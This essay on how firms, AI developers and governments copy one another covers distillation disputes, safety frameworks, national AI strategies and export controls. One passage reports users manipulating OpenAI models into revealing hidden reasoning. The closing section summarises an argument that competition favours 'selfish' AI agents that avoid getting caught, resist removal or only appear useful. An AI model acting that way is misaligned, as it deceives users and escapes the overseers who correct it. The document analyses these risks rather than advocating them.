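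*Why do firms imitate each other?* (Lieberman and Asaba, 2006) divides the motives for copying into two groups. Firms may copy because they think others have better information, or because they want to keep level with their rivals or soften competition. A firm with the second motive doesn't need the practice to be good. If it matches its rival's expensive new factory and the factory fails, both firms lose money, but neither falls behind the other.

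Asaba and Lieberman had already studied both motives among Japanese soft-drink makers in *Why Do Firms Behave Similarly?* (1999). They compared which of ten kinds of drink were sold by each of the ten largest makers in Japan and in the United States. On their index, which equals 1 when two companies sell the same kinds, the average was 0.87 in Japan and 0.41 in the United States. Copying explains only part of the gap. Japanese makers own vending machines and need enough products to fill them, while small American makers can sell through the bottlers of Coca-Cola and Pepsi.

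Whom the Japanese companies followed is evidence of their motives. They followed larger competitors into entirely new kinds of drink, as they would if they took a big company's entry as a sign of demand. For example, a producer of edible oils launched the first honey drink in 1985, the much larger drinks company Suntory followed in 1986, and 28 firms introduced one in 1989. In established categories, companies more often matched competitors with similar resources, which suggests rivalry.

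Even well-reasoned copying can lead a whole industry into a mistake. Suppose that a new drink has an even chance of selling, and that each company runs a market test that is right two times in three. The first two companies get positive results and launch the drink. A third gets a negative result but should launch anyway, because two positive tests outweigh one negative. Every later company is in the same position, so the others can't infer its test result from its launch, and that result influences no one's decision. If nobody wants the drink, there is a one-in-nine chance that the first two tests are both wrong, and then every company launches it. Economists call this an information cascade.

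### Who chose what

To tell whether a competitive change was blind or deliberate, an observer needs to know who made the decisions behind it, what they knew and whether they had an alternative. The result alone won't show this, because a lucky copier and a careful one may end up with the same practice. Records of the decision are better evidence. Whether or not the practice helped, a company copied deliberately if it looked for firms where the practice had failed, tried it on a small scale and rejected the parts that didn't fit. It copied more or less blindly if it did whatever the market leader did without asking why.

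Whether an outcome was blind or deliberate also depends on which effect is in question. The jurors who convicted Andersen were deciding whether it had obstructed justice, not whether large companies should have a choice of four big auditors instead of five. Similarly, every Japanese company that launched a honey drink in 1989 chose to do so, but nobody decided that there should be 28 of them.

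## How do practices spread among AI companies?

Most of the improvement in AI models since 2023 has come from developers that were already building them. On an index of capability that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023 and its GPT-5.5 scored 158 in April 2026, a gain of 32 points by one company. In early 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average 8 points behind the best closed models, which customers can use only through a service. If the developers of those open models had all gone out of business, the average score across developers would have risen by less than 8 points. Some developers are further behind, but they would have to be very far behind for their removal to explain a gain of 32 points.

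The rise therefore came mainly from changes within surviving companies, through either copying or invention. A leader has no one ahead of it to copy, though it can borrow ideas from companies behind it. It is harder to tell whether followers keep up by copying or by inventing.

### Training on a rival's answers

Practices can spread through distillation, in which developers train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In the version that Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible answer. Companies that sell access to their models don't reveal the information this requires, as the researcher Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* Rivals instead collect the teacher's written answers, such as worked solutions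 to mathematics problems, and train their own model to predict them. They don't need the teacher's parameters or any knowledge of how its developers built it.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes the technique as widely used in training that year's leading models. Disputes arise when a company distils a competitor's model against its terms of service.

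Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, MiniMax copied deliberately, choosing the abilities it wanted and switching quickly to a better model.

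OpenAI made a similar accusation in September. Its models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI hides this reasoning from users. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that users had manipulated the models into reproducing the hidden reasoning in readable form. OpenAI counted 4,000 suspicious users in late July and 15,000 a few days later, when it said it had stopped the campaign. It blamed people working for Moonshot for a core part of the activity but published no evidence.

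The Chinese government has defended the accused companies. In July, after American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, China's Ministry of Commerce called the charges baseless and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In September, American security agencies issued a warning covering six companies. The ministry replied that distillation was a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The first defence denies the conduct, whereas the second says there is nothing wrong with it.

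Public documents show that distillation of American models is common in China, but they don't show that it takes the form Anthropic and OpenAI describe. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other records. In one project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train a model made by Alibaba. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work. Alibaba's own researchers described using two OpenAI models to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. In its documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation in general but doesn't tell companies to distil American models.

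American companies also copy from Chinese ones. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its first model. It could do this openly because K2.5 is an open-weight model. If Moonshot's use of Claude helped to train K2.5, some of Claude's habits may have reached Thinking Machines' model through K2.5.

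### How much of the catching up is distillation?

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design mattered too. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also thinks that distillation is far from the main driver of Chinese progress, though it gives a model a useful start in learning to reason.

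Lambert tried to estimate the size of the effect from Anthropic's figures. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. An open model he helped build used about 20 billion at the equivalent stage of training, so the amount is large enough to matter. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are too few to have made much difference. He adds that a developer can't just train on all of a teacher model's answers, because the wrong mixture sometimes makes the student model worse.

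Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that distillation helps most when a model enters a new field and its developers have no good examples to start from. After that, developers rely increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training reinforces what succeeded. The model has to make those attempts itself, so a rival's answers can't replace them. The training of the Thinking Machines model followed this pattern, starting with examples from other models, including K2.5, and then using most of the remaining computing power for reinforcement learning.

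Inherited quirks can distinguish copying from parallel invention. For example, some Chinese models produce text identifying themselves as Claude. Lambert attributes this to training on Claude's outputs, since a model that learns to predict text also picks up phrases that recur in it. The quirk shows that some copying took place, but not how much of a model's ability came from it.

The White House said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3 (Washington Examiner, *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*). Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16. Lambert thinks the five weeks between the releases were too short for Fable 5 to have had much influence on K3.

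Moonshot's K3 was 95 days behind the closed models by one measure when its weights came out. The company's next model, K3.1 Pro, was only 64 days behind in November, after OpenAI had shut down the alleged campaign. If Moonshot had depended mainly on that campaign, its lag should have grown. But it may already have collected enough data, found other accounts or switched to other teacher models, so this is only weak evidence.

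Distillation probably lets followers save on computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu (now Z.ai), put together, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that an American model can answer a difficult question once and a Chinese team can then train on the answer repeatedly. Distillation can therefore replace some of the expensive work of finding good answers, but not the rest of the training.

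### A few months behind

The delay between leaders and followers is short by the standards of other industries, but estimates vary with the test.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag on its release day, counting from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score. By this method K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives. Release-day figures therefore make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they usually are.

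Epoch AI has published several estimates and collects them in *Open-weight models*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of tasks that models can complete, and *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 public and private tests.

| What the estimate is based on | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|
| Overall capability, October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Overall capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
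| Length of tasks completed, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Public tests | 4–6 months |
| Private tests | 8–10 months |

Followers look closer to the leaders on public tests, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen. The conversion from points to months is also uncertain. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year on its index since September 2024. At that pace, the 8-point gap in 2026 would take about seven months to close, not four.

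These estimates all compare open models with closed ones, which only roughly compares followers with leaders. Some followers keep their models closed, and leaders have unreleased models that would make the true delay longer. A short delay also doesn't show how followers caught up, since distillation, published research and independent work could each take a few months.

### How reasoning models spread

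Reasoning models spread by several routes at once. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek released a comparable open-weight model, R1, on January 20, 2025. On the same day, Moonshot published a paper on its own reasoning model, trained in a similar way.

DeepSeek and Moonshot couldn't have learned the method from each other's papers, which came out at the same time. But both knew OpenAI had announced that reinforcement learning on reasoning worked and that results improved with more of it. OpenAI kept the details secret, but competitors now knew where to look. Similarly, Alchian's travellers would have found petrol much faster if one of them had told the others which direction to drive in.

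OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had obtained the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek's researchers in effect denied this in a 2025 *Nature* paper on their method, which said they had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages in their data contained some. They had also trained one version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without first showing it any examples of reasoning. This is good evidence that a developer could get the main result without copying another model's reasoning, but it doesn't rule out indirect help, because R1-Zero started from a model trained on those web pages.

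After DeepSeek released R1, other companies had its published method and weights. Lambert, quoted in Willison (2025), observed that some Chinese companies began building such models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many needed just six months to come close to the best open models. By then the practice was spreading through both new entrants and existing developers, as happened among California's thrifts.

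Staff who change companies bring knowledge that is not in outputs or papers, including which experiments failed. Denrell's work suggests that knowledge of failures is especially valuable because outsiders see mainly successes. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Meta hired many researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other competitors in the summer of 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed. In April 2026, Meta's Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch's index, one point below GPT-5.4, which OpenAI had released a month earlier. The new staff probably helped, but Meta also spent enormous sums on computing power, and nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from what the recruits had learned elsewhere.

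### Do companies copy restraint?

Copying can transfer an ability without its safeguards. For instance, Anthropic warns that a model distilled from Claude is unlikely to keep Claude's protections against helping build biological weapons. Restraint has to spread by other means, and published safety frameworks are the clearest example.

Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability and committed Anthropic to having stronger safeguards in place before its models went beyond each level. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks by February 2025, and four more joined them afterwards. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates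 AI models, had counted twelve published frameworks by 2025.

This looks like a practice spreading from one company to its rivals, as Anthropic had hoped. But the frameworks also had common sources outside the industry. METR's staff had worked out the basic idea and promoted it to developers. The British government asked seven leading companies to set out their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs in the last days before the February 2025 deadline, which suggests that the promise to governments mattered at least as much as Anthropic's example. California has required large developers to publish a framework since January 2026, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also calls for one. In DiMaggio and Powell's terms, the pressure has become more coercive and less mimetic.

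The expensive part of a framework is a promise to delay or stop, and developers have made that promise increasingly dependent on what their competitors do:

- In October 2024, Anthropic added a note that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection.
- In April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than the competitor.
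- In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to halt training whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead.

The reasoning resembles the last row of the Cournot example, in which a firm that cut its output gained a little but its rival gained more. A developer that delays a model may make everyone safer, including itself, but its competitors get the customers, so they have little reason to copy the delay. Clauses that refer to competitors can also spread weak safeguards, because they permit one developer to weaken its safeguards when another's are weak. The clauses could spread stricter safeguards if every developer matched the strictest, but none of these three revisions requires that.

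### Companies that left

Leading AI developers have rarely gone out of business, but several smaller ones have stopped competing after a larger company hired their staff. In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the employees of Inflection, including its co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, and reportedly paid the company about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept in June 2024. In August, Google hired the founders of Character.AI, which made chatbots that play characters, and licensed its technology for a reported $2.7 billion.

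The buyers and the founders chose these outcomes. Each deal left a company in place, so a register of firms would show no closures, but an independent developer of large models had disappeared. Its knowledge survived because the people who held it now worked for a bigger rival, much as members of a defeated Mae Enga clan joined their relatives elsewhere. The British competition authority treated Microsoft's deal as a merger despite its legal form, but cleared it.

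Character.AI later went bankrupt as well, announcing its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. By then it had largely given up training its own large models, following the Google deal, and faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval, and the company says the service will continue. The families who sued, the managers who took the company into bankruptcy, the bidder, and the 42 state attorneys general who objected to a sale of users' chats all shaped this outcome, but none of them was choosing between methods of building AI. A count of frontier developers should therefore date Character.AI's exit to 2024, when it changed its business, rather than 2026.

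The Pentagon deliberately excluded Anthropic. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, a federal court in California found in August 2026 that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

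A powerful customer had punished Anthropic for refusing to allow certain uses, and competitors could see that they might be punished for doing the same. But the punishment did not reduce the practice by shrinking Anthropic, because the company was growing very fast elsewhere. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) put its annualized revenue above $65 billion in August. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing fourfold each year, compared with threefold at OpenAI.

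### Shifting shares and a short record

Customers have moved between AI developers much more than developers have closed. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. Menlo invests in Anthropic, so its figures deserve some caution. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that Alibaba's Qwen family went from 1% of new adaptations of open models in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. These shifts did not require OpenAI or the earlier suppliers of open models to close.

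A shift in market share doesn't show which practice customers were rewarding. Businesses may have moved to Anthropic for its coding ability, its prices or its sales staff, but its other practices, including its safety policy, also came to account for more of the market.

The number of capable developers has grown. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first model in Epoch's data to score 150. By May 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot and Alibaba had also reached that level, though Alibaba only just did, and the scores have margins of error of several points. This counts developers above a fixed score, and the number close to the leader at any moment may not have grown.

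Estimating how often developers drop out requires a list from the start of the period, because a list of today's leaders omits those that failed. In 2023 the British government approached seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three years later, only Inflection has left the competition to build the most capable models. That is about 5% a year, the same as the turnover among California's thrifts, but one exit is too few to establish a rate. If the true rate were 15% a year, there would still be an 18% chance that no more than one of the seven would leave in three years.

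Investors have also kept AI companies in business through losses that would have closed most small businesses. Survival so far has therefore depended partly on investors' confidence. Dosi and colleagues found that profitability hardly affected the survival of young American companies, which suggests that this is not peculiar to AI. If investors lost confidence, several developers might close within a year. As with states that fell to the same army, their closures would be closer to one test of how the industry finances itself than to separate tests of how each company builds its models.

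## How do governments respond to one another's AI programmes?

No state has lost its independence because it fell behind in AI. For now, competition over AI can change states only if governments copy one another, prepare for what they expect a rival's AI to do later, or gain and lose power without any state being eliminated. Governments copied the Prussian army after watching it win two wars, but most have had to act on forecasts about AI. In September 2017, for example, President Vladimir Putin said that whoever led in AI would rule the world (Horowitz 2018, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*).

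### Ninety-five strategies

Canada published what many regard as the first national AI strategy in 2017, and China and Finland followed in the same year. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) lists 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. That is about 15 new countries a year up to 2020 and about nine a year since, so the fastest growth came before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

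Some governments named the countries they were responding to. China's State Council wrote in July 2017 that major developed countries were treating AI as a way to strengthen their competitiveness and security, and admitted that China still lagged behind them. The Obama administration had published an AI research plan nine months earlier. In July 2025 the Trump administration titled its plan "Winning the Race".

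Faveri and Bhasin read 74 strategies available in English, including updates of earlier ones. Of these, 71 support national AI research, 68 call for ethical use and 59 aim to make the country a leader in AI. Only 23 include human rights among their goals, and fewer than 30 emphasize legislation and regulation.

Faveri and Bhasin describe the common goals as strong convergence, but the goal of leading in AI was common in every year they studied, so on that point the strategies were alike from the start rather than becoming more alike. Officials may have copied the first few strategies, hired the same consultants, or thought of the same goals independently. The direction of influence can also be unclear. African countries' strategies matched the African Union's more closely than European ones matched the EU's, but the African Union adopted its strategy only in 2024, after several of its members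 had published theirs.

### Buying computing power

A government can publish a strategy without committing money to it, so spending is better evidence of how seriously it takes its rivals. In January 2025 President Trump presented Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. Three weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised to fund "AI gigafactories", very large public-private computing centres. She cited the European physics laboratory CERN as a model, but the Commission has been open about its rivals. When it invited bids in July 2026, it was seeking to close the gap with the United States and China, according to ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). European leaders also feared that foreign suppliers could use Europe's dependence on them against it.

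The European Commission wants seven AI gigafactories and speaks of €30 billion, two-thirds of it from private investors. So far the EU has firmly committed only about €1 billion, which it expects member states to match, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The chips will come mainly from the United States. CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) reports that the Commission has signed letters of intent with three American suppliers, AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm. Europe is therefore copying its rivals' data centres without yet having a chip industry like theirs.

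China started earlier, in 2022, with a state programme called "East Data, West Compute" that moves data processing to western regions with cheap energy. Hanso (2025), in *More than Meets the AI*, reports that China already had 633 large data centres and 14 national supercomputing centres in 2023.

In August 2024 Britain's new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh, saying its predecessor had never set the money aside. It revived the Edinburgh machine in June 2025. At least the first decision probably had more to do with the budget than with foreign rivals, since the threat from them had not fallen and then risen again over those ten months.

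### Safety institutes and laws

Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes, which test advanced models for dangerous abilities, around the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and India had followed by early 2025. Nearly all of them used the name "AI Safety Institute". The shared name is good evidence of copying because the work doesn't require it. The same reasoning applies to the Chinese models that identify themselves as Claude.

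The institutes had similar names but different resources and tasks. Britain started its institute with £100 million and soon had it testing leading companies' models. The US Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in 2024. Some of the others worked mostly on guidelines and research. The British and American institutes, which were the first two, changed direction in 2025. Britain's was renamed the AI Security Institute in February and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June, though both continued to test models.

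The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, could affect companies elsewhere even if no other government copies it. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains that the Act covers companies outside the EU if their AI systems affect people in the EU. Companies also sometimes apply European rules worldwide because one set of rules is simpler than two. Scholars call this the Brussels effect. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) shows little sign of it, since only Mistral, a French company, referred to the Act in its privacy documents. But the Act's first duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, and a privacy policy is not the most likely place to mention them.

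Some governments have copied parts of the EU's AI Act. South Korea passed a law in December 2024 that also puts stricter duties on riskier uses of AI. But its largest fine is about $20,000, whereas the EU can fine a company up to 7% of its worldwide sales. Vietnam passed a law with risk categories in December 2025, and Brazil's Senate approved a similar bill in 2024.

Other governments did not follow the EU. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI and has no penalties, and a Canadian bill that resembled the EU's law lapsed in January 2025 when the prime minister suspended Parliament. In the same month President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety. In November 2025 the European Commission itself proposed delaying the EU's rules for high-risk systems by up to 16 months, partly because the technical standards were late and partly to help European companies compete.

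### Armies

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory predicts who can afford and absorb a military innovation. In 2018 he argued that if the algorithms armies need resemble commercial ones, military AI should spread quickly and narrow the gaps between armies. If the most important uses come from military research, or if computing costs exclude all but the richest, the leaders should keep their advantage. He wrote that no army had yet used AI in a way that counted as a military innovation.

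Commercial AI has since reached armies quickly. In 2024 Chinese researchers, some of them from a military academy, described a military intelligence chatbot they had built on Meta's open-weight Llama model. In 2025 NATO bought a version of Maven, the American system that Horowitz had described as an early experiment in analysing drone video. He had also mentioned DeepMind as a company that refused to work with armed forces, but in December 2025 the Pentagon made Google DeepMind's Gemini the first model on its new AI service for staff.

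In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that can steer themselves to a target after jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Each army quickly sees which devices work in combat and can copy them. Preparing for a war that hasn't happened is harder. In 2023 the Pentagon launched its Replicator programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years, openly aiming to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. It had reportedly delivered hundreds by the deadline.

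These cases support Horowitz's first forecast about how fast AI spreads, but don't show that the gaps between armies have narrowed. An army may use a rival's chatbot to write reports without becoming any better at fighting.

### Copying a weapon and copying an industry

Ding and Dafoe (2023) argue in *Engines of power* that rapid spread of this kind is a poor guide to military power. They class AI with electricity as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that keeps improving, has uses almost everywhere, and needs changes in other technologies to deliver its full benefits. Such a technology strengthens armies through many small applications and by making the whole economy more productive. Both effects take decades and favour armies that can draw on strong civilian industry.

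The evidence comes from the electrification of warfare. Armies and navies got searchlights, telephones, radio and better aiming of ships' guns, rather than the electric rays that writers in the 1890s expected to destroy armies. Inventors had built practical dynamos by 1866, but even the leading armed forces did not fully adopt important electrical equipment until just before the First World War.

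Russia tried hard to keep up, paying for research, training scientists and subsidizing companies. It was skilled at particular applications, such as electric mines, and jammed Japanese radio in 1904. But it lacked a broad electrical industry. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones, and the Germans could read Russian radio messages and took 100,000 prisoners.

A poor country with a rigid army might have failed at any new technology, so Ding and Dafoe also looked at submarines, which needed a much narrower set of skills. Russia came much closer to matching Britain there. British submarines sank 15 merchant ships in the Baltic, while Russia's best class sank eight in 1916–17. Russia could therefore copy a weapon, though not the industry behind electrification.

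Ding and Dafoe acknowledge the limits of a single case, and the contrast is imperfect because Russian submarines suffered when the war cut off supplies of German engines. Still, the case bears directly on Europe's plans. Russia bought transformers and measuring instruments abroad and could not replace them when imports stopped. A European gigafactory full of American chips would have a similar weakness.

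Ding and Dafoe's argument about timing is weaker. They suggested that AI's full military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s if the technology followed electricity's schedule. AI has improved much faster than most people expected when they wrote, and an army can install software without rewiring its buildings. Retraining officers and changing how armies buy equipment may still take many years. But a shorter delay would not remove the advantage of a large domestic AI industry.

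### Stopping the copying

In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. A few weeks earlier, the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies, instead of aiming, as before, to stay just a couple of generations ahead. The government tightened the rules in 2023, and in December 2024 extended them to high-bandwidth memory, which supplies AI chips with data.

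A year later President Trump loosened the US export controls on AI chips, saying that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that importing three million of these chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. But Chinese officials had already been discouraging companies from buying American chips in order to help domestic suppliers, so any shortage is partly China's own choice.

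Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated the computing power of Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. Their estimate was equivalent to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, or between 3% and 12% if we allow for the uncertainty about Horinger alone.

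By the same measure, the EU's seven gigafactories would together have about 1.3 times the capacity of Colossus 2 if they opened today with Nvidia's current chips and the minimum number the tender requires. Construction will not begin until 2027.

Comparing two sites exaggerates China's disadvantage if China spreads its chips over more places. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at about an eighth, including smuggled chips and those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

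Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to export controls. That is plausible, since Huawei designed competitive phone chips until American rules cut it off from Taiwan's factories in 2020. But the rules could hurt so much only because China's own factories were already years behind, the kind of industrial weakness Ding and Dafoe emphasize.

The controls also give China a stronger reason to produce its own AI hardware. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese production grows. It also expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte of memory by then, up from nearly three times, so more memory alone will not let Huawei catch up. Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting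 Global Compute Landscape*.

So far the controls have held back China's chips much more than its models. With perhaps an eighth of the world's computing power, China has produced an open-weight model that was about three months behind the best closed ones in early December 2026. Efficient methods, rented and smuggled chips, and distillation all help explain how. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026) describes how American officials and companies moved against smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation at the same time in November. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind. If they do, it will be hard to tell which of these measures was responsible.

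### Evidence, fear or prestige?

Between 2018 and 2020, 46 more countries published AI strategies. The first strategies were then at most three years old, so these governments had few results to learn from. Most must have acted on expectations, or because others were acting. Fear of a rival is a possible motive, but only 15 of the 74 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin read list national security as a goal. They note that governments may put such aims in separate defence documents. Prestige would help explain why 59 strategies aim for leadership in a field where few countries can lead, though some have a narrower goal, such as Kenya's to become Africa's main AI hub.

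Counting similar policies cannot show why governments adopted them. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) studied the public lists that governments keep of their own AI systems. Similar lists cluster in time and place, which the paper treats as consistent with copying but not as a test of what caused the clustering.

Internal papers would help more. If officials had studied foreign results before deciding, cabinet papers and budget requests should mention them. If officials were afraid, the papers should discuss particular rivals and what they might do. It also helps to see what governments do when the government they copied changes its policy. If South Korea and Vietnam keep their rules for risky AI while the EU postpones its own, they probably want those rules for reasons other than Europe's approval.

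Researchers could also compare countries that differ for reasons unrelated to AI. Countries that have applied to join the EU must eventually adopt its laws, while some of their neighbours trade with the EU without that obligation. If only the applicants copy the AI Act, the promise of membership matters more than the Act's merits.

In January 2025 the Biden administration announced limits on how many advanced chips most countries could buy, but exempted 18 places, including ten EU members. The rule could have tested whether fear of losing access to chips drives public computing programmes. If it does, Portugal, which was not exempt, should have responded more strongly than Spain, which was. But the Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply. *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* (Haeck, 2026) reports that five countries now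 back plans for the largest gigafactories. Germany, Italy and Spain had been exempt, while Greece and Portugal had not. That gives no sign that the threatened limits mattered, but they never took effect, and the exempt countries were mostly richer.

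## Is competition over AI a case of natural selection?

By a common definition it is, even if AI companies and governments mostly copy each other. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, takes three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- Variation: AI systems differ from one another.
- Retention: later systems resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some kinds of system spread faster than others.

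AI clearly meets all three conditions for natural selection. Retention doesn't require anything to reproduce or die. A new system can resemble an old one because its developers reused the old design or data, or because it learned from the old one's behaviour. Hendrycks expects companies with weaker designs to copy stronger ones and treats this as part of the process. In one of his examples, Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, and Microsoft replaced it with Edge, which uses the same underlying technology as Chrome. Competition eliminated Internet Explorer but not Microsoft, which survived by copying its rival.

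### Counting firms or counting methods

Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes. Suppose item $i$ in a population has a trait of size $z_i$ and leaves $w_i$ successors, whose trait differs from its own by $\Delta z_i$ on average. If $\bar{w}$ is the average number of successors, the average trait changes by

$$\Delta\bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w_i, z_i)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w_i\,\Delta z_i)}{\bar{w}}$$

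Biologists usually call the covariance "selection", and it is positive when items with more of the trait leave more successors. The other part measures how much successors differ from the items they came from.

Whether copying counts as selection depends on whether the items are firms or uses of a method. In the earlier example of ten firms, three weak firms copied the strong ones and average productivity rose from 110 to 116. If the items are firms, each leaves one successor, itself, so the covariance is zero and the whole gain of 6 comes from changes within firms. If the items are uses of a method, each use of the better method left 1.6 successors on average (five uses became eight) and each use of the worse one left 0.4 (five became two), so the covariance is 6 and the whole gain comes from selection.

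Evidence that developers imitate one another therefore can't refute Hendrycks. But the equation is an identity, like the productivity decomposition, so it can't show how strong selection is or which traits it favours.

Hendrycks also needs to argue that competition will favour selfish AI. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. One company might tell its AI agents never to break the law, and another might tell its agents only to avoid getting caught. The second company's agents have more options and will sometimes do better. A system that is hard to remove from a company's operations is more likely to be in use years later, and one that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful.

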